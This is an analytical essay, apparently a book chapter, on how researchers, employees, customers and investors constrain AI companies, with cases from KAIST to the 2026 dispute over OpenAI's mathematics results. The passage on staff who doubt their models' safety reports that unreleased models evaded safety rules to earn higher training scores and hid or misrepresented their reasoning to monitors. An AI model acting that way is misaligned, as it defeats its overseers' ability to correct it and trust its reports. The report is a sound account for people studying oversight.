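In April 2018, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university. KAIST had opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems, and the researchers feared it would develop autonomous weapons. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the university would not develop weapons without meaningful human control. He did so almost at once, and the organiser, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, called off the boycott within days.

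The boycott of KAIST led to a public promise not to develop autonomous weapons because a university depends on its reputation among researchers abroad. But KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open, so the promise may not have required it to change anything.

OpenAI tried to create a new norm in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce false or abusive text. Many researchers objected, because openness was the existing norm and they could not check claims about a model they did not have. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy, and they estimated that reproducing it would cost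 about $50,000 in computing.

The staged release delayed GPT-2 by nine months, but OpenAI had imposed the delay on itself. OpenAI did not return to its earlier openness afterwards. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 instead of giving the model away, and in 2023 it left GPT-4's size and training data out of its report on the model, citing competition as well as safety. Companies can easily follow a norm of withholding dangerous models because secrecy also protects their business.

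Conferences can enforce rules more directly, by rejecting papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to have a statement about the work's broader impact, including possible harms. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were about the consequences and who would bear them. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance.

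NeurIPS replaced the mandatory statement with a checklist in 2021. Neither study could show that the rule had changed which research authors chose to do. Authors wrote the statements after finishing the work, and a company that disliked the rule could publish elsewhere.

### Open letters and the companies' response

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter requested in March 2023 was much closer to Asilomar. It would have covered all systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

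No leading company announced a pause. In April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a concession. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a rival to GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. At least one company, Google, kept training during the six months, so the absence of a model clearly better than GPT-4 in that period does not show that companies complied.

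The institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence with no fixed length, to be lifted only once there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Well over 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Two weeks after the statement, Microsoft announced a team to develop what it called "humanist superintelligence". OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 despite its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

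Several company leaders have since said they would support a coordinated slowdown. The letters may have made that position more respectable. But the leaders made these offers after a summer of alarming incidents, and a company loses nothing by offering to slow down unless its rivals agree to do the same.

The main difference from 1974 is that Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments immediately, whereas most signatories of the AI letters were not training frontier models and could only ask others to stop. Those they asked stood to lose a great deal of money by stopping, so G in the inequality for penalties was very large. A company that ignored the letters lost only some goodwill, mostly among people who did not work for it.

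### Protection for researchers who test without permission

Researchers also expect to be free to test each other's claims, but with AI models, the company being tested controls access. METR and Transluce negotiate their access, but an independent researcher usually opens an ordinary account and accepts terms of service that may forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. If the researcher tries anyway, the company can close the account or, in principle, sue. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator reproduced scenes from well-known films.

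In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith research. The legal part is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to let an independent body review suspensions. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and journalists signed a supporting letter.

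The researchers found that several leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, already offered some legal protection, but mostly for conventional security research such as finding a way into a company's servers. A researcher who showed that a chatbot gave racist advice might not qualify. Some companies also kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith, the question a critic and a company are most likely to dispute.

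In 2025 Longpre and a larger group also proposed a shared system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form, and a central body would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same problem. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

Companies have adopted the parts of the safe harbour that suit them. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders who defeat certain safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons, but the companies choose who takes part and impose confidentiality. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, Google and Meta, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, but outside researchers are not parties to that agreement. By late 2026, no leading developer appears to have adopted the full safe harbour, which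 would include independent review of account suspensions and protection for research on any kind of harm.

Companies reasonably worry that criminals could also claim to be doing research. But the proposal would protect only people who follow published rules, and it would burden companies far less than a pause in training. Companies have not accepted even this, which suggests that peers have little leverage when their demands would mainly raise p, the chance of exposure.

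### The dispute over AI proofs

Mathematicians have tested their influence on AI companies more thoroughly than anyone else. In June 2026 a working group published the Leiden Declaration, which makes recommendations about AI to mathematicians, institutions and policymakers. Mathematicians had a specific complaint within weeks.

At the start of August, OpenAI announced ten results by its model Astra. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. One concerned how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of many dimensions. Its key argument first appeared in a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, and Miller accused OpenAI of misconduct. The other combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019 to settle an old question about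 the algebraic objects called groups.

OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but it corrected the wording after the criticism. This is a clear example of peers changing what a company said, though the correction required little of OpenAI. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician, told Howlett that OpenAI's own mathematicians had tried to give proper credit, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* accepts responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, but mathematicians also expect authors to say where their ideas came from.

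The conflict grew in September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Сизов, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused the company of pressing him not to name a co-author from Anthropic on the solution of a major problem. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had drawn on his work with Codex, its coding tool. That week, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticised it.

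Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on September 11. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that it grew out of a week of discussions and that the signatories thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation. They objected that companies rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

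Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed, replying on Proofs and Prompts that standards of proof and understanding have always evolved. Mathematicians already accept results, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proofs are too long for any one person to absorb fully. He is right that a proof can be valuable before people understand it, but his argument does not answer the complaint about credit, which applies to short proofs too.

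### What the mathematicians asked for

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. According to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the mathematicians chose to form an independent group instead. Its nine members, who include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they accepted no limits on what they may say in public, apart from confidentiality. He also confirms that OpenAI's response to the medallists' declaration led to the group's creation. His account is useful evidence linking the company's change of approach to the protest, because it comes from outside the company.

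OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, reports that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems since the company began training it on August 28. The company wanted advice on how to release the results.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. Companies that continue should publish significant results as soon as possible. When a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. When nobody does, the company should search the literature for related ideas, cite them even if the model found them independently, and produce a readable version of the proof.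 The company should also pay for the work of understanding the proof, but existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money.

A week later, on October 6, OpenAI released its manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which OpenAI listed 63% as fully solved. Сизов compared the release with the group's requests, and the two accounts together show which requests OpenAI met.

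| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did by October 6 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders cannot use | Kept doing so |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released them about two weeks after announcing them |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten |
| Have software check the proofs, as far as possible | Supplied a complete check in the proof language Lean for 42% of the problems |
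| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, with a public record of corrections |

OpenAI met the requests that required little sacrifice and partly met several others. It ignored the first request, which would have required the most, because unsolved problems are useful for measuring and advertising a new model. Publishing prompts and summaries would not have been expensive, but it might have helped competitors.

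Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that OpenAI's math release would never pass peer review because the company had not explained its procedure. He was right that the procedure was unexplained, and other scientists cannot repeat the work without it. He was wrong that nobody knew the failure rate, since the figure of about 4,000 attempts gives a rough one.

OpenAI also said publicly that it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its advice. The group declined to assess how well the company had followed its recommendations and left that to the mathematical community. This was a mistake, because the nine members were better placed than anyone to make that assessment, and a point-by-point one would have made it harder for OpenAI to present the consultation as an endorsement.

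### OpenAI's offer of October 26

OpenAI changed its approach again for its next release, which it announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The release contained three results. One settled the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and with it the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some computing problems are. The last concerned the forces inside atomic nuclei. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the new work. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each result.

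OpenAI now described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". This was more modest than the August announcement, and the company was conceding the mathematicians' point that a proof nobody understands is unfinished. But the description also lowers the standard OpenAI has to meet, because an author has to understand a paper and answer for it, while someone who supplies data can leave much of that work to others.

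AGMAI objected to the arrangement. In a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), it expressed respect for the experts but said understanding should develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version. Since that was complete, AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

In November the company offered broader access. OpenAI's *Science* lists an expansion of its academic programme to give 200,000 researchers free use of its frontier models. This will help many scientists, but it probably does not cover unreleased models, which AGMAI asked about in its first request. A mathematician with a free account would still be competing against a stronger system that only OpenAI could use.

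### What peers can still withhold

Mathematicians changed how OpenAI released its results. The company corrected a false claim, sought advice, which it had not done in August, disclosed roughly how often its model had failed, and brought in outside experts. The mathematicians did not change which problems the company worked on, which model it used, or whether it published.

Journals have lost much of their power in this dispute. A referee's main sanction is to refuse to certify that a proof is correct, and software such as Lean can now certify proofs instead. Peer review still matters for judging whether a result is new, important and properly credited. But when OpenAI releases hundreds of results at once, newspapers report them long before any referee could assess them.

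The mathematicians' demands were also in tension. In September they criticised OpenAI for rushing, and in October AGMAI criticised it for waiting. Both complaints can be fair, since careless citation and selective access are different faults. But a company facing several demands can meet only the convenient ones and claim to have listened.

The day after the October 6 release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI altogether. AHM's *Statements* (2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". There is no public sign that many did stop, and OpenAI found experts to serve as shepherds later that month. KAIST would have had trouble replacing the goodwill of researchers around the world, but OpenAI employs its own mathematicians and needs only a few willing outsiders, who are easy to find because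 the profession is divided. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes both excitement at the discoveries and alarm about peer review and the future of graduate students.

The companies may also weaken the norms unintentionally. Mathematicians have long shared unfinished ideas because colleagues would give them credit. According to Сизов, some now fear that a company will notice a promising approach and spend tens of millions of dollars to finish the proof first. If they respond by keeping their ideas secret, their own departments will have less of the openness they are asking of OpenAI.

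Peers probably have the most leverage left through hiring and personal reputation. A company does not need to publish in journals, but the mathematicians it employs may want to return to a university, win a prize or keep their friends' respect. Departments and prize committees could refuse to credit anyone for an AI-generated result until its sources are cited and a named person can explain it. Unlike a declaration addressed to the company, such a rule would give people inside it a personal reason to argue for better conduct, though it would not stop a training run.

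## Employees, customers and investors who refuse or leave

Employees, customers and investors can withdraw the labour and money they supply to a company. Most of the mathematicians who criticised OpenAI had little to withdraw, because they had never worked for it or paid it anything.

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choices open to dissatisfied employees, customers and investors in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, for example by resigning, cancelling a subscription or selling shares. Voice means complaining to the people in charge and trying to change their minds. Hirschman argued that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, and that loyalty can keep those people from leaving long enough for their complaints to work.

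Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman argued that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to the lorries. Similarly, if an AI company's most worried researchers resign, it may face less internal opposition and continue with the same plans.

A threat to leave constrains a company only if the people making it are hard to replace. Suppose 40 engineers say they will resign over a contract that would bring in $50 million of profit. If the company can replace each of them for $500,000, losing all 40 would cost $20 million, so it keeps the contract. If each departure would delay a product and cost $3 million, losing all 40 would cost $120 million, so a company that believes the threat gives up the contract.

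Even when a company gives way to people who leave, a rival may take on the work it drops, which defeats the purpose of leaving. People who leave may also start a rival themselves. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over its approach to safety. OpenAI hired other people and now has a strong competitor to race against.

### Google in 2018 and 2024

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. After employees learned of the contract early in 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

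The employee protest at Google is strong evidence of constraint, because the company's managers wanted the Pentagon contract and gave it up during the protest. The contract was small, at roughly $9 million to $15 million, but leaked emails showed that managers expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. The protest did not stop the project, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

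The second protest concerned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021. That year, according to JTA, a group of Jewish Google employees signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with Israeli entities. In April 2024, protesters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and California for several hours, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, and kept the contract. Pichai told staff that the office was no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

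Several things had changed in six years, and two cases cannot show which mattered most. Google would have lost far more money by leaving Nimbus than by letting Maven expire, although Maven might have grown. Leaving would also have been harder, since Israeli officials had said when they awarded the contract that its terms barred the companies from cutting off services because of a boycott.

The 2024 protesters also had less leverage than those of 2018, who included many engineers at a time when technology companies were competing fiercely for people who understood machine learning. By 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, had cut 12,000 jobs, and it could easily replace a few dozen protesters. Google would have looked vindictive if it had dismissed the thousands who signed a letter in 2018, but it could present the 2024 dismissals as punishment for disrupting the office, although some of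 those dismissed said they had only watched.

The most likely explanation is that Google by then had less to lose by refusing the protesters and more to lose by agreeing with them. If so, its conduct in 2018 is weak evidence of what it would do today over a contract of similar importance to its business.

### Staff who doubt that their models are safe

The researchers who build the most capable models are probably the hardest employees in the industry to replace, and many of them are worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. They find ways around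 safety rules when cheating earns a higher score in training, and the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models inside the companies and sell only selected products built on them. That would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also prevent customers, graders and independent researchers from examining the models.

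Neither company denied the account. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. That delay could be a constraint, but Anthropic did not say its employees had asked for it.

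Although two dozen anonymous sources are a lot for a news story, they are a small fraction of the workforce at companies with thousands of employees. They may also be more worried than their colleagues, since contented employees have less reason to call a reporter. But other accounts describe similar concern. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks as saying in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right about seniority, the employees with the most leverage also have the most doubts, but they have not used that leverage together.

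Employees who leave AI companies in protest have so far mostly left one at a time. Some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies quit in protest or spoke out in February, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported. No public evidence shows that either company changed a plan because of any of these departures. A single resignation brings a day or two of news coverage, and the person who resigned no longer attends the meetings where colleagues decide what to build.

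Concern among employees who stayed may have had more effect. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". But the Hugging Face break-in had also put OpenAI under outside pressure. The company released Astra the following month.

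Researchers who think their company is reckless may still stay, because one who leaves alone gives up influence and probably a good deal of money, and may expect someone less careful to take over the work. If 200 senior researchers jointly promised to stop work on a model unless it passed a particular test, the company could not easily replace them all, and each would know that the others were taking the same risk. No such commitment is publicly known at either company. This leverage may not last. Mills lists AI research among the areas in which the unreleased models are advancing rapidly, and a company whose models do more of the research will depend less on its researchers.

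Employees can also use their leverage against oversight. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave, which remains the most effective known threat of this kind at a leading AI company. They had a popular leader, valuable shares and a single demand that was easy to meet. Employees who want their company to slow down would be asking colleagues to accept a lower share price because of a danger they may not agree on.

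### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to a unit of the Israeli military. Employees had protested against this business for more than a year, and the press had investigated it.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | The Associated Press (AP) reported on the Israeli military's heavy use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services |
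| May 15 | Microsoft announced that its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza |
| August 6 | The Guardian reported that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud |
| August 15 | Microsoft announced a new review |
| August 19 and 20 | Protesters led by Microsoft workers gathered at its headquarters |
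| September 25 | Microsoft disabled the unit's cloud storage and AI services |

AP's *Microsoft reviewing Israeli military's use of its tech amid worker protests* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced the review a few days before the August protests began, which counts against those protests as the cause. Earlier protests are harder to rule out. PC Gamer describes a year of employee protests, campus occupations and shareholder discontent.

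The best evidence comes from comparing Microsoft's two responses. In May, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged concerns from its employees and the public about media reports. It interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, but changed nothing. It acted seven weeks after the Guardian published evidence in August about a particular unit and a use that Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited. Protests had continued over the summer, but the Guardian's evidence was the main new development.

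*Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) credits the Guardian. In it, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the newspaper had sources with information Microsoft could not obtain itself, because the company had promised not to look at its customers' content. Microsoft's own review had relied on business records, such as financial statements and messages. Smith had a reason to thank reporters rather than protesters, since Microsoft had dismissed several of the protesters and would not have wanted to encourage more. But his explanation fits what changed between May and September.

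The Guardian's story was therefore probably necessary for the decision, and the protests alone were not enough. But the story relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources within the company, so some employees seem to have had more influence by talking to reporters than their colleagues had by occupying offices. The protests may also have made it harder for Microsoft to let a second review end as the first had.

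Microsoft lost some revenue and goodwill with an important customer because of the decision, but it kept the rest of its work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity. According to SC Media, Hossam Nasr, a former employee who had helped organise the protests, called the decision "a significant and unprecedented win" but far too limited. Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend any further business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli authorities.

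The military may not have lost much. An Israeli official played down the effect, and The Forward repeats the Guardian's report that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that the company would examine national security contracts more closely before signing them and expand employees' channels for reporting concerns, including anonymously. This gives employees a better way to raise concerns internally, but Microsoft still decides what to do with a report. The Decoder notes that nobody examined the contents of the military's data, so the inquiry could not establish everything the unit had used Azure for.

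### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Hirschman placed boycotts between exit and voice, because customers leave but offer to return if the company changes. Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to leave ChatGPT, at first because of OpenAI's political ties. It grew quickly at the end of February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

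QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants on March 2 (Farrant, 2026), 2.5 million later that month (FOX 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*) and four million by June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). These figures included people who had shared the campaign's messages or promised to stop using ChatGPT, as well as those who had cancelled a subscription. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if four million people had left, they would have been less than half of 1% of its users.

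*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites independent estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that show a sharp reaction over a few days. On February 28, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Claude rose to first place in Apple's US app store, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

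The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday and by another 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so the falls probably reflect normal weekend habits as well as anger. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday, and ChatGPT's audience on phones was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. Other research firms confirmed the rise in Claude's downloads but said the causes might not all be political, according to Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement*.

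These figures end on March 3, so they don't measure how many people stayed away. In July, OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion users, which suggests that new users soon outnumbered any who had left.

OpenAI kept the contract but amended it. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against the use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. This is moderately good evidence that pressure constrained the company, since OpenAI had already announced the deal without that wording. But the boycott was only one source of pressure, as lawyers and some OpenAI employees had also criticised the terms, and the company could change the wording without giving up any revenue.

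The revenue OpenAI could lose to the boycott was closer to the value of the Pentagon contract than the user numbers suggest. The contract was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). At $20 a month, OpenAI would lose that much if about 830,000 subscribers left for a year, which is roughly a fifth of the participants QuitGPT claimed by June. But most people use ChatGPT without paying, many who cancelled may have returned, and a first military contract can lead to larger ones.

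The Pentagon also left Anthropic as a customer, and its departure punished the company for keeping a restriction. As a single customer with a large budget, it could do this in a day, without persuading millions of people to act together.

### When boycotts win concessions

Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, studied 133 boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. They targeted 177 companies. About a quarter of the boycotts won some concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The success rate for all boycotts is presumably lower, because the study left out those that no major newspaper covered.

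Companies seldom conceded to boycotts because of lost sales. Many people who support a boycott never bought the product, and others keep buying it. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says media attention predicts a boycott's success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying.

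Share prices may be part of the explanation. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) found that, on average, a company's shares fell by half a percent after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Large companies were more exposed. Highly admired companies lost little at first but then attracted far more coverage, so they had good reason to settle early.

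QuitGPT had much of what King's research recommends. It targeted one famous company whose reputation was already suffering, and it drew worldwide coverage. But OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in March 2026, so its executives had no daily share price to worry about. A boycott after a stock-market listing might worry them more, and Anthropic is already exposed to such a boycott.

Attention from a boycott can also help the target. When people called for a boycott of the food company Goya in 2020 because its chief executive had praised President Trump, Trump's supporters bought more of its products. Lee (2022) reported that Cornell researchers found national sales rose for a few weeks and then returned to their earlier level. Where customers stopped buying Goya's products, sales also recovered within weeks.

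King later wondered whether companies might do better to wait, since people now move quickly from one controversy to the next. QuitGPT's organisers are now also asking politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, according to their *Bleeding the Future*.

A boycott over safety would face a further difficulty, because customers who object to how fast all the leading companies are developing AI have no obvious company to switch to. The Pentagon deal was easy to explain, and customers could switch to a company that had refused it.

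### Shareholders' votes

An investor who dislikes a company's conduct can sell its shares, but somebody else buys them, so the company loses no cash. The price hardly moves unless many investors sell together. Shareholders who want to change a company therefore often keep their shares and press its management, for example through shareholder votes.

In the United States, even small shareholders of a listed company can propose an action, such as publishing a report, and put it to a shareholder vote. Most such proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass. At the largest AI companies, proposals about AI have failed.

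| Company | Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2024 | A report on the risks of how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | A report on misinformation created with AI | About 18% |
| Meta | May 2024 | A report on misinformation created with AI | About 17% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | A committee of the board to oversee AI | About 10% |

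Alphabet's and Meta's founders hold shares with ten votes each, so the percentages at those companies are not directly comparable with those at the other two. In 2024, Meta had roughly 2.2 billion ordinary shares with one vote each and 345 million ten-vote shares, nearly all held by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The ten-vote shares carried 3.45 billion of the 5.65 billion votes, or 61%. If Zuckerberg had opposed the proposal and every other shareholder had supported it, it would have lost by about 61% to 39%.

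The same numbers can be used to estimate how the other shareholders voted. If the holders of 80% of the ordinary shares voted, they cast 1.76 billion votes out of a total of 5.21 billion, including Zuckerberg's. The proposal's 17% support was about 890 million votes, so although it lost by a wide margin, it received about half of the votes that Zuckerberg did not control.

Every share has one vote at Microsoft and Amazon, so founders' votes do not explain the results there. Jeff Bezos owned about a tenth of Amazon, so the proposal there failed because most other investors also rejected it. Large fund managers tend to side with the board, and some may have thought a new committee would achieve little.

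A shareholder proposal can influence a company even if it fails. In 2011, McDonald's shareholders voted down a request to replace its foam cups, but enough supported it to get the company's attention, and McDonald's began using paper cups in its American restaurants within two years, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?*. Microsoft commissioned an independent study of its effects on human rights after shareholders objected to some of its sales to government agencies, and published the results. Both changes were fairly cheap, and none of the four proposals about AI would have made a company delay a model or give up a contract either.

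Shareholders have since lost some of this leverage. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission said that for the coming proxy season they would stop judging most disputes over whether a company may leave a proposal off the ballot. A company now runs less risk when it excludes a proposal, although the shareholder can still sue.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private when these votes took place, so the rules for listed companies did not cover them. Anthropic's outside shareholders can now vote, but its founders' special share gives them a narrow majority of the general vote, so a proposal would need the founders' support.

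### A coalition with $11 trillion

Investors can also approach companies privately. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social effects, organised a coalition for this purpose in 2022. By November 2025 it included 64 investors who managed $11.3 trillion, along with 14 civil-society groups. Small teams of investors wrote to technology companies, asked for meetings and compared what they learned.

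World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that the coalition first asked 44 companies to publish principles for the ethical use of AI, and 19 did so within about a year and a half. Some told the investors privately that the pressure had prompted or hastened their decision. These statements are better evidence of the coalition's influence than timing alone, but the companies had a reason to flatter their shareholders. ChatGPT was also released two months after the coalition began its work, and many companies would have published something about AI anyway.

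The World Benchmarking Alliance describes AI principles as a "safe" disclosure. Since 2024 the coalition has also asked for evidence that companies apply their principles and assess how their AI affects human rights, among other things, but it has obtained much less of this. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that none of 200 companies showed that it had carried out a comprehensive assessment of its AI's effects on human rights. Nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024.

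The largest companies were generally the least willing to talk. Of the 76 companies that the investors had contacted by late 2025, 52 responded in some way and 31 agreed to a meeting. Microsoft gave them access to its chief responsible AI officer, but Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta offered at most a brief acknowledgement, and Nvidia stopped engaging after a productive first conversation in 2024.

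The $11.3 trillion these investors manage overstates their leverage, because only part of it is invested in these companies and they would not necessarily withdraw that part. Many large funds also track a market index, so they cannot sell Nvidia or Alphabet without abandoning the strategy their clients chose. If a shareholder will neither sell its shares nor vote against the directors, the company can safely ignore its letter.

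The alliance now recommends that investors name the companies that do not respond, go directly to their boards and file more shareholder proposals. Naming companies takes little effort and might influence those that care about their reputation with investors. At Meta and Alphabet, where the founders can outvote all other shareholders, investors would still have to persuade the founders.

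## How companies influence those who watch them

Large AI companies can ignore many of their critics, as several of them ignored the investors' letters. They can also make criticism rarer or milder by funding the critics, hiring them, controlling what they see or taking legal action against them.

Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees, differs from persuasion. An assessor who drops an allegation because the company produced good evidence against it has done the job properly. If the assessor drops it to win another contract, the company has partly captured them. Readers can seldom tell from the assessor's report why the allegation was dropped, and the assessor may not be sure either.

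Money and job offers mainly lower q in the inequality for penalties, because they make an overseer who has seen a problem less willing to act on it. Control over access and information lowers p, the chance that anyone who could react learns of the problem. Legal pressure can lower both, since a group that spends its time answering lawyers investigates less and may hesitate to publish.

### A list of 27 tactics

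*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which AI companies influence the governments that regulate them. It groups these under direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Many of these tactics also work on private overseers.

| Route | What the company does | Closest mechanisms on the list |
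|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays for critics' projects, research or conferences | Funding research and education; sponsoring events |
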